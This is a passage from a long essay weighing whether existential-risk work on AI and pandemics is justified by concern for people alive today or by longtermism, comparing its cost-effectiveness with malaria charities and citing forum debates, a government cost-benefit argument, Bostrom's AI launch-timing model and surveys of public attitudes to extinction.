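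| Alexander's break-even price | $30 million cuts the risk by one in a million | 0.003 | $4,300 |
| Malaria charities | Same number of lives as the fall in risk shown | 0.0025 | $5,000 |
| Thornley's comment | $400 billion cuts the risk by half a point | 0.001 | $9,000 |
| Lifland, biology, unadjusted | $250 billion cuts a 3% risk by a hundredth | 0.0001 | $104,000 |
| Lewis, single-number inputs | $100 billion over a century cuts a 1% risk by a hundredth | 0.0001 | $130,000 |

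The ranking flips when $1 billion reduces risk by 0.0025 points. The most optimistic calculation uses a figure 40 times higher and the most pessimistic uses one 25 times lower, so the two differ by a factor of about 1,000. The commenter on Lewis's post assumed ten times as much risk as Lewis did, and thought that spending $1 billion once would achieve what Lewis expected from $1 billion a year for a century.

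The surveys can help estimate the size of the risk, but not how much spending would reduce it. Another commenter on Lewis's post described an earlier model in which 10,000 researchers reduced the risk by one percentage point in ten years. The model gave a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life. He admitted that the input was "just pulled from the air" and that the cost should have been ten to a hundred times higher, or more.

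### Who would be alive to save

The optimistic figures also assume that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, which may be too many for AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in the comments on the survey of safety leaders, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now living in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. If he is right, money spent on preventing a takeover saves about half as many lives as calculated here.

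Timing also matters, because people alive today will die of other causes while the risk lasts. Lewis puts the average person's remaining life at 32.5 years. If the danger is spread evenly over a century, on average only about a third of today's population will still be alive when a catastrophe comes, and they will be older. This correction is smaller if the danger comes early. In both of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, the experts' median estimate of the risk by 2050 is half their median estimate by 2100.

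With both corrections, the $325 in the reply to Thornley becomes about $2,000, which is still cheaper than malaria nets. This assumes that by reducing the risk by 1%, the commenter means a whole percentage point. If the commenter means a hundredth of a 10% risk, which is how Lifland read the similar figure from 80,000 Hours, the cost is about $20,000 and nets are much cheaper.

Counting smaller disasters, by contrast, makes the work more valuable. Measures that stop a pathogen from killing everyone will usually also stop one from killing 100 million people, which is much more likely to happen. One commenter on Lewis's estimate wouldn't have been surprised if including smaller disasters made the work ten times as valuable. That is plausible for air filtration and vaccines, but less so for refuges, which might let a few thousand people rebuild civilisation while nearly everyone else died. Lifland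 noted that the proposed fund's price range relied partly on refuges, and so understated the cost of risk reduction for anyone counting only present lives.

### As the field grows

A donor also has to ask what the next dollar will do. One commenter on Lifland's post, who had written about this for 80,000 Hours' newsletter, guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk is very cost-effective. But he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, perhaps hundreds, and thought returns at that margin would probably be 10 to 100 times lower. He suggested that reducing the risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion now, and reducing it by another point more than $100 billion.

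At those prices, the first point saves lives for $125 each and the second for at least $1,250, so both are more cost-effective than malaria charities. If a third point cost ten times as much as the second, it would save lives for $12,500 each and be less cost-effective than those charities.

Lifland wasn't sure that the cheap opportunities come first in AI safety. He thought the field might still be too young to have any obvious ones, and it was unclear to him whether past work, other than building the field, had done more good than harm. His best guess was that returns are logarithmic throughout, or perhaps increasing for the first $100 million.

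If returns are logarithmic, the cost of a further reduction rises in proportion to what people have already spent. Suppose each doubling of total spending lowers the risk by *b* percentage points. When total spending has reached *S*, the next point costs *S* × ln 2 / *b* at the margin. Setting that equal to $400 billion gives the level of spending at which malaria charities become the better buy:

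- about $580 billion if a doubling lowers the risk by one percentage point
- about $58 billion if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point
- about $5.8 billion if it lowers the risk by a hundredth of a point

Someone who thinks a doubling is worth a tenth of a point should therefore favour AI safety or biosecurity while the field is small, and expect to change her mind if it attracts tens of billions in funding. MacAskill made the same point in his reply to Alexander. People who care about the present and people who care about the distant future may agree on what to do today, but he called that agreement "a very fragile state of affairs", which could end as the field gets more money or the evidence changes.

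The newsletter writer concluded that existential risk is a contender for top priority even when only present lives count, but that making it the clear priority probably requires valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Alexander, also commenting on Lifland's post, doubted that such rough numbers could guide how to divide money. He also said his own view depends on something like the idea that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths, so it doesn't rest on present lives alone.

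### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley ask only whether reducing catastrophic risk passes the US government's cost-benefit test, not whether it is the best way to help people.

The argument starts from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

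Next they need a price for reducing that chance. Economists observe how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, or ask people what they would pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average, a sum called the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

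Shulman and Thornley then estimate the cost of a ten-year package of measures at about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion would go to pandemic defences, including a national system for monitoring wastewater, and up to $10 billion each to nuclear risk and AI. They think the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To support this estimate, they imagine a vast set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

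The benefit to Americans follows from these inputs:

- Multiplying 0.1% by 5/9 and by 330 million people gives about 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if every benefit arrived at the end, leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the $400 billion cost. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if the government ignores everyone born later. With assumptions they consider more realistic (a risk reduction of half a percentage point, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

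The 0.1 points are still a guess, but Shulman and Thornley's second argument for the pandemic measures depends on it much less. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, a chance of 1% a year, so preventing one in five would be enough to justify the cost. This is the most convincing part of their case, because people have lived through such a pandemic and know roughly how often they occur.

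### Ord's reply

Ord was sympathetic to the idea that concern for present people justifies substantial government spending on existential risk, but he doubted that these estimates were enough to establish this. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States, and by his reckoning its government values each life about a fifth as highly, so the package would do about 25 times worse there. On the conservative figures, £1 of spending would return about 6 pence.

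Ord also pointed out that a cost-benefit test applies to each part of a package, not just to the total. Suppose half the money achieves three-quarters of the reduction in risk. That half costs $200 billion and brings about $485 billion in benefits. The other half costs the same but brings only about $162 billion, so the government shouldn't fund it. Since the whole package passes only narrowly on the conservative figures, he expected an American government to fund something notably smaller. Officials also tend to dislike basing large spending decisions on speculative numbers.

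Thornley answered that he and Shulman had chosen assumptions that worked against their case. They had rounded up the costs, charged them all at the start, used the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate, and left out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. With more reasonable assumptions, he thought, each measure could plausibly pass a cost-benefit test by itself. Smaller countries could share the cost in a coalition. He agreed that speculative estimates are a major problem, but wondered whether it would help to say that an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

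He answers the charge that the package only just passes well, but his remark about bias isn't quite right. An estimate can be correct on average and still be too high most of the time. If a project has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and otherwise does nothing, its expected effect is 0.01 points, but 99 times out of 100 its real effect will be zero. People who pick the projects with the highest estimates will also tend to pick ones that somebody has overestimated.

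Ord and Thornley also disagreed about what role future people should have in the government's case. Shulman and Thornley warn that a policy founded on the overwhelming value of future generations would demand too much of present citizens. For example, a government might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for projects such as underground colonies whose residents never leave. Ord replied that longtermists don't propose such policies and can accept limits on the sacrifices a government may impose. He had suggested that the world should spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target.

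Thornley accepted that many arguments for longtermism don't lead to extreme demands. But he objected that, unlike cost-benefit analysis, they don't let a government work out how much an intervention must reduce risk per $1 billion spent to be worth funding. He and Shulman would add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations, and he was happy for campaigners to use longtermist arguments if these helped to get worthwhile measures funded. Ord thought they often would help, since many voters and politicians find cost-benefit analysis boring or even repellent.

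### Why malaria nets can still win

A policy can pass the government's test and still be a poor choice for someone who wants to save as many lives as possible. The government compares the policy with other ways to protect Americans, and is willing to pay $7 million or more per life saved. An altruist can save someone in Nigeria for a thousandth of that. Lifland therefore thought that effective altruists should compare the work with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, rather than judge it by the American government's willingness to pay.

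On Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, the package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves, far less than the Department of Transportation would pay. It also protects people in other countries. Cutting the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each, which is still 16 times the cost of saving a life from malaria. If the package cuts the risk by half a percentage point, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, about three times the malaria figure.

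But a person who works on government policy doesn't have to pay the $400 billion herself. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of getting the package adopted. Even on Shulman and Thornley's conservative guess about the package's effectiveness, the campaign would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $200 each. She should subtract the good that the government would otherwise have done with the money, but at $7 million a life, $400 billion would save only about 57,000 Americans, compared with the 5 million people the package would save. The 1% is invented, and a campaign with a one-in-10,000 chance would cost $20,000 a life, more than malaria nets do. Still, a graduate who cares only about people alive today could sensibly spend her career lobbying for pandemic defences if her chances of success are good enough, and give her spare money to a malaria charity.

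## Where the two justifications recommend different work

Both a longtermist and someone worried about living people would want a graduate to lobby for pandemic defences. Alexander thought in 2022 that longtermism rarely leads to different conclusions from "thoughtful short-termism", and that the differences hardly affect practice.

One of his exceptions was economic growth. A longtermist might pay for work that raises growth by 0.01 percentage points a year, which would make the world only 1% richer after a century but about 10% richer after a thousand years. Alexander rarely saw longtermists do this. Most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within 100 years and wanted to influence which of these happens, as would a careful planner who looks only 100 years ahead. A chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* gives Alexander some support. According to *Summary thread*, the chapter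 finds that merely bringing progress forward can hardly match the value of reducing existential risk, because the benefit doesn't grow with the length of the future.

One commenter on Alexander's post found it suspicious that the two justifications agree so much, since it would be odd for someone to start caring about an enormous number of future people and keep the same priorities. Alexander's claim is easier to test on particular projects than on whole fields such as biosecurity.

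### The last one per cent

Suppose one pandemic would kill 99% of the 8 billion people alive today and another would kill all of them. Someone who counts only living people would consider the second about 1% worse, because it kills 8 billion people instead of 7.92 billion. A longtermist who accepts Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, and expects the 80 million survivors of the first pandemic to rebuild, would consider the second about 63,000 times as bad. On this view, the deaths of the last 1% account for 99.998% of the loss, because they also prevent all later generations from being born.

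In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two, but argued that the difference between the last two is greater. Barnes (2023), in a set of short forum posts titled *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, used the example to warn that people who talk only about global catastrophic risks mostly miss the difference between the two wars.

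The factor of 63,000 holds only if the survivors would certainly rebuild. In the comments on Barnes's post, titotal saw no reason why they wouldn't, since people would still be able to learn to read. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that if only a few thousand people were left, they would be vulnerable for a long time, and the risks would add up until the population recovered. If survivors failed to rebuild one time in ten, the 99% pandemic would cost 50 trillion future lives in expectation, and extinction would be only ten times as bad. A longtermist who believed this should worry more about the 99% pandemic if it was more than ten times as likely as extinction, and titotal suspects it is far more likely than that. A virus that deadly would probably burn out before it reached every bunker, remote village and Antarctic base.

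An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of project. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 99% of people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills everyone. Survivors of the 99% pandemic fail to rebuild one time in ten. A donor can afford one of three projects:

- Ordinary preparedness, such as vaccines, air filters and wastewater monitoring, makes each pandemic a tenth less likely.
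- A recovery plan, with stores of seed and tools, saves 1% of the survivors from starving and lowers their chance of failing to rebuild from 10% to 7%.
- A refuge holds 10,000 people. In half of the pandemics that would otherwise kill everyone, the people inside survive and rebuild.

| Project | Living people saved, in expectation | Future people saved, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preparedness | 8.7 million | 100 billion |
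| Recovery plan | 8,000 | 150 billion |
| Refuge | 5 | 250 billion |

The donor who counts only living people should choose preparedness, and no plausible change to the inputs would make her prefer the refuge unless she had a place in it. The longtermist should choose the refuge, but his ranking is much less secure. If preparedness made each pandemic 25% less likely instead of 10%, it would do as much for future people as the refuge, so longtermists can also have good reasons to work on vaccines.

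Recovery planning would do more for living people in a disaster that kills mainly through hunger, such as a nuclear war whose smoke blocks the sun. A commenter on Alexander's post thought research on feeding people after such disasters is probably highly cost-effective even from a short-term perspective.

Both donors use expected value but differ over counting future people. Someone could also want the refuge without calculating anything, because she thinks humanity should go on. But direct concern can also give someone little extra reason to protect the last few survivors. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Zabel, considered a disaster that killed "only" 99.99% of people comparably bad to extinction.

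The same difference pushes longtermists from biosecurity towards AI. Judging by the forecasts in the last section, the two dangers look similar in size to someone who counts only people now living. But humanity can recover from most pandemics, and it might never regain control from an AI that took over. A longtermist could therefore consider a takeover nearly as bad as extinction, even if it killed about half of the people now living, as Ryan Greenblatt guessed. Someone who counts only those deaths would consider it about half as bad as extinction.

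Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3%. If both fields were equally neglected and tractable, a longtermist would want the biology graduate to stay in biosecurity only if she were more than three times as good at it as at AI safety, which a trained biologist may well be. Pablo argues against dismissing biology because somebody might design a catastrophe to kill everyone, and a deliberate attack could reach people whom an ordinary virus would miss.

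### Safety that lasts

Someone worried about her own family wants the risk to be low while they are alive, whereas a longtermist wants it to fall and then stay low, which is called existential security. A commenter on Alexander's post thought people had discussed this difference surprisingly little, given that the longtermist argument fails without such security.

Suppose that, in the model David Thorstad used, the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. Halving only this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value, while halving the risk in every later century but not this one adds nine centuries' worth. To a longtermist, the second reduction is worth 18 times as much as the first, but it is worth almost nothing to anyone alive today.

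The commenter thought lasting safety might require international cooperation, help from AI, or faster economic growth to get through the dangerous period quickly. Some of this work would also protect living people. A treaty that stops laboratories from making dangerous viruses lowers the risk now and may still lower it in 2150. But faster growth might raise the danger for a few decades in order to shorten the dangerous period. People who count only the living should oppose that, while a longtermist might accept it. The disagreement again comes from whether one counts future people, and someone can care directly about their great-grandchildren's safety without calculating expected value.

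Expected value and direct concern can lead to different choices when the safest future is a modest one. As another commenter on Alexander's post pointed out, a total utilitarian could prefer a 1% chance of a glorious future among the stars, with a 99% chance of extinction, to a certain five billion years on Earth. The gamble has the higher expected value if the glorious future is more than a hundred times as good as the one on Earth. Someone who cares about future generations but doesn't maximise expected value can refuse the gamble.

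### A better future, or only a longer one

The definition of existential risk also covers futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* gives examples such as permanent technological decline and values that an AI or regime fixes forever. Its author had previously argued that people could justify all work on existential risk without longtermism, but now thought this was true only of work on extinction risk.

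Some commenters doubted that these cases separate the two groups. They argued that permanent decline would be terrible for people alive today, and that preventing an AI from imposing its values on everyone takes much the same work as preventing it from killing them. Another commenter replied that many other things are terrible for living people too, and that a longtermist would rank permanent decline much higher.

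*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the opening essay of a series from the research group Forethought, distinguishes "Surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction, from "Flourishing", which means improving the future that humanity gets if it avoids them. As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that its future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one.

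Eliminating the danger would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible value, a gain of 2% of that value. Making the future as good as possible would add the remaining 90% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the danger.

These figures measure the size of the two problems but not how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that Flourishing is comparable in priority to Surviving. His suggestions include preventing a few people from gaining too much power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it correctable, and deciding how to govern space.

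Here both calculation and future people matter. Most people would be delighted with a world like today's without its worst flaws. MacAskill thinks such a world might still be far closer in value to today's than to the best feasible future. To see that as a disaster, one has to compare values over an enormous future. MacAskill also accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

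*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* says this is plausibly one place where people need longtermism to justify the work. But its author suspects that the practical recommendations may be familiar ones, such as stronger institutions and less concentrated power. A mother who fears that her children will grow up under an AI-backed dictatorship has enough reason to support these without knowing what the best feasible future is.

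### Digital minds, vast suffering and animals

People may also disagree about which beings count. Zabel could imagine that the well-being of digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own) will come to matter more from an effective-altruist point of view than the risk of misaligned AI, and that protecting them will conflict with reducing that risk. Suppose researchers make a system safer by confining it and repeatedly retraining it, and the system suffers. Someone who cares about digital minds might want the researchers to stop, while a parent afraid for her children might want them to continue.

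Longtermism doesn't create this conflict, because the system would already exist. It can raise the stakes, though, because longtermists expect most sentient beings to live in the distant future and to be very unlike people today. People recruited only through fear for their families may have little interest in the system's suffering.

The case for reducing risks of vast suffering, or s-risks, depends more directly on concern for future beings. A cruel regime that becomes permanent in 150 years will harm nobody alive now, so someone who cares only about living people can ignore it. Some longtermists consider preventing such outcomes more urgent than preventing extinction. Barnes points out that if the future is likely to contain more suffering than happiness, perhaps because factory farming continues indefinitely, preventing a catastrophe could make things worse overall. A person has to count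 future beings and weigh their suffering against other people's happiness to reach that conclusion, so direct concern for her children would not lead the AI researcher to it.

Someone who counts animal suffering and considers only the next few decades might conclude that human extinction would be an improvement, because it would end factory farming, although its effect on wild animals is unclear. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* argued that people who think this way need longtermism, because only the hope of an incredibly good distant future gives them a reason not to welcome extinction. This reverses the usual assumption that concern for the near term supports the work and longtermism is an optional extra.

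A strict person-affecting view avoids the conclusion because it gives no weight to chickens that don't yet exist. Most farmed chickens alive today will be dead within months whatever happens to humanity. Anyone who thinks it is plainly wrong to let people die for the sake of chickens can also reject the conclusion, without doing any calculation. So the disagreement comes from relying on calculation as well as from including animals.

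### How fast to build AI

In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill worried that if advocates taught non-longtermists that AI was important, those people might realise how much it could do for them, judge the danger small by comparison, and want it sooner. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how someone might make that calculation.

Much of the paper is about how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Suppose everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year of waiting, and would live another 1,400 years on average after a successful launch. If launching today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, waiting another year for safety research increases people's life expectancy only if the research reduces that chance to below about 7.8%.

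A longtermist would accept a much smaller reduction in risk for each year of delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, as long as no other danger grows in the meantime. Someone who counts only the living needs a reduction of about 2.2 points. Both figures come from expected-value calculations, and they differ because only the first counts future people.

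In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best delay is no more than a few years. If safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it improves very slowly, waiting gains people little. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so it can be best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

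*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. It concludes, worryingly, that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such people would respond to a safer design by launching sooner.

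Greenblatt, commenting on Barnes's post, also thought that the possible benefits of AI could account for most of the expected value for living people. If a good outcome made their lives more than 1,000 times better, keeping them alive to see it would matter much more than providing malaria nets, and speeding up AI would plausibly do more for them than making it safer.

Direct concern needn't support any of this. Häggström expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world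 they understand. Adding up years of life leaves out these wishes, and it leaves out whether people consent to the risk.

People who care only about the living therefore disagree among themselves, and here their disagreement comes from calculation. Häggström is probably right that most parents would refuse the gamble for their children. Yet a woman whose husband has Alzheimer's disease might want superintelligence quickly out of direct concern for him, without being a utilitarian. Bostrom himself says in a preface that important factors outside his models would affect which timeline is best overall.

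### When circumstances change

Alexander's claim holds up fairly well for whole fields but badly for the choice of projects within them. Longtermists and people worried about their families both have reasons to support biosecurity and AI safety, but they may disagree about refuges or how soon to build superintelligence. New evidence could also lead them to disagree where they now agree.

MacAskill promoted longtermism instead of fear of extinction mainly because he thinks people should promote their goals, since the best means to a goal can change. In the 1970s, for example, campaigners taught environmentalists to oppose nuclear power, and many still hate it, although he considers it one of the best clean technologies. If AI progress slowed over the next ten years and the danger looked smaller, people who had joined out of fear might move to unrelated work, while longtermists would look for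 the next best way to improve the distant future.

This is good advice for a longtermist, but it assumes his goal is the right one. The AI researcher's goal is to keep her two young children safe from AI. If that danger passed, she would have no reason to take up space governance, and leaving AI safety wouldn't be a mistake.

Ollie Base, replying to Zabel, imagined that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and settled on saying only that effective charities offer a clear and enormous opportunity to do good. That message is enough to motivate someone to earn money and give it away, without any mention of scope sensitivity or expected value. Base thinks the movement might then have taken much longer to identify existential risk as a priority.

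The people behind 80,000 Hours followed roughly this path, from global poverty in 2009 to AI in 2016. People who had joined only because malaria nets work would have had little reason to switch with them. But Zabel notes that many people came to existential risk through the rationality community, a separate network interested in reasoning well, so the field would have had some recruits anyway. Base also conceded that the movement's priorities hadn't changed much recently.

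Jelle Donders added that someone looking for the most important problem will take existential risk seriously for as long as it seems to be that problem, but someone who joined because of existential risk may never learn to look for anything else.

By November 2023 several organisations had changed their language. Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist community-growth team after global catastrophic risks, and Giving What We Can had made a similar change to one of its cause areas. Barnes was mildly against the shift. He thought it would bring more people and money to catastrophic risks, but feared it would hurt other long-term work, such as reforming institutions or investing money for future generations. He also feared the loss of cause impartiality, the willingness to work wherever one can do the most good. Recruits who had never learned to think that way wouldn't switch to helping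 the present generation, as they ought to, if longtermism proved false and work on catastrophic risks made sense only on longtermist grounds.

Zabel replied that she shared some of these worries. Barnes had attributed the shift almost entirely to public relations, but Zabel had drafted her proposal in the summer of 2022. She thought many people doing outreach were mainly concerned with catastrophic risks or AI, and described their work in longtermist terms out of habit. Forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner had since strengthened her view. She wanted effective altruism to remain a strong way into the work, and had proposed only a moderate shift away from it for a few years.

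Her reply deals with much of the objection. The people who divide money between causes need to be able to change their minds about those causes, but an engineer who calibrates wastewater sensors doesn't, and a field can have both. The commenter Arepo also doubted that there was much other work to lose, because longtermists had concentrated on extinction and done little to improve the future in other ways.

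*Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* lists what longtermist thinking has contributed, including early work on digital minds, s-risks and the idea of existential risk itself. Those are important ideas, though few of them have produced jobs for which only a longtermist would apply. That is roughly the complaint in *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*

By 2025 some people wanted to stop arguing about the general view. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* favors a collection called "Essays on Space Governance" over one on longtermism. It recommends asking of each proposed action whether people can predict its effects, whether those effects will last, and why this generation should act instead of leaving the problem to wiser people later.

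Moral philosophy alone can't settle whether to build a refuge. Two longtermists who agree completely about the value of future people can still disagree about building one, because they disagree about whether the survivors of a pandemic that killed 99% of people would rebuild civilization.

One commenter accepted that people can do excellent AI safety work without being longtermists, but thought that most people who think clearly about how strange the future could be are longtermists. They also thought that other researchers' work often suffers because those researchers don't try to think about this. Like the commenter, the post's author had no data, but guessed there was a 10–40% chance that talk of longtermism had put off talented people who would have done useful work.

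Another commenter expected the two groups to agree for perhaps a few decades, until governments and others had funded the cheap ways to reduce risk. After that, longtermists would turn to stranger projects, such as preventing people from spreading wild animal suffering to other planets. The graduate's career will last about that long, so she may be able to take the pandemic job now and decide about longtermism later in her career.

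## What the public already cares about

Nanda and Alexander wanted advocates to lead with the danger to people alive today because they thought most people would already care about it. Psychologists and pollsters have tested parts of this assumption.

Caring can mean several things. A dental hygienist might tell a pollster that human extinction would be terrible, but rank it below better healthcare, sign no petition about it, and never consider leaving her job. Researchers have mostly asked people whether these dangers matter and how they rank against other problems. A few have asked what might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician, both much smaller commitments than retraining to work on AI safety.

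### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit expected most people to reject his view that the last 1% of deaths would make the greatest difference. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his prediction on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible.

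Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which gap was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second gap counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants, chosen at random, answered a changed version of the question. Some read about zebras instead of people. Some read about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but didn't kill them. Some were reminded that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. The rest read that this future would be very long and better than today in every way, with no war, crime or depression. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

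| What participants read | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the immediate deaths, most of which have already happened by the time 80% are dead. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, more people notice the loss of the species. (In the American sample, the effect of sterility could have been chance.)

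The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order. Among readers of the plain version, that was 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students. Excluding them doesn't explain the main result. When all the British participants are counted, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 67% did after reading about the good future.

These answers give some support to both sides. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and they felt strongly that it needs preventing (an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Most people seem to be thinking of the deaths, so a recruiter who talks about the deaths starts from something they already believe. But many people also reach the longtermist's conclusion when a wonderful future is described to them. That description presented the future as certain, however, and the 183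 Americans expected the real one to be only about as good as the present, so a longtermist would first have to persuade them that it will be better.

The researchers also surveyed 71 people, mostly men, who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who answered the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to the work. But they recruited partly through the Effective Altruism Newsletter, whose readers had probably seen Parfit's argument before, so people could have become interested in the cause first and formed the judgement later.

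### Large numbers and single victims

People who concentrate on immediate deaths often don't care in proportion to how many there are, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect. In the best-known experiment, from 1993, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group could save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88. If they had valued every bird equally, the third group would have offered 100 times as much as the first.

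Some of this may be about money and not about birds. Someone with $80 to spare can't offer $8,000, however much she cares.

The economist Richard Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, accepted that researchers can get results like these but blamed badly designed questions. People may not understand what they would be paying for, or may doubt that anyone will deliver it. He counted more than 30 experiments that had compared separate groups. He also rechecked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's famous claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that they would pay about 50% more.

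Carson also pointed out that Exxon sponsored a 1993 collection of research attacking these surveys, and that Desvousges and Kahneman were among the experts who testified for oil and chemical companies. Such companies have an obvious interest in whether anyone can put a price on dead birds, because they may have to pay for them.

His defence supports the surveys more than it supports expected value. People who will pay 50% more to protect a whole province do care about scale, but a 50% increase is far from proportional. The calculations about extinction assume proportionality, so that eight billion deaths matter 8,000 times as much as a million.

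Psychologists have also claimed that people give more to one identifiable victim than to victims they know only as a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) argues that identifiable victims get too large a share of the help because they evoke more sympathy. This would support a recruiter who prefers to talk about a student's little brother rather than billions of strangers.

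The evidence for this effect has become much weaker. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the study and found no support for the effect. They estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in people's responses, with an upper bound of 0.3%.

Another team recruited 1,835 Americans to repeat a similar experiment by Kogut and Ritov. Participants read about either one or eight sick children who needed a drug costing $500,000 in total, with or without the children's names and photographs. They said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Names and photographs didn't affect the amount, and neither did the number of children, although the same $500,000 would have saved eight lives instead of one.

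A recruiter therefore shouldn't count on a photo of one victim to move people when a statistic doesn't. But these experiments were about strangers, so they don't show whether a parent responds more strongly to a threat to her own children. Alexander's appeal to "you and everyone you know" relies on that stronger response.

### A priority, but not the top one

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys conducted in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In one American sample of 185, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing this risk and should spend 11%, whereas Ord's longer-term target is 1%.

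It is easy to agree that something should be the top priority when no alternatives are mentioned, and the result changed when people had to compare extinction with other issues. Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

People ranked extinction low even though most thought it was possible. The median American estimate was a 5% chance within a century, and about three-quarters of respondents put it at 1% or more. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention became the top priority. In a Chinese sample of 143, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

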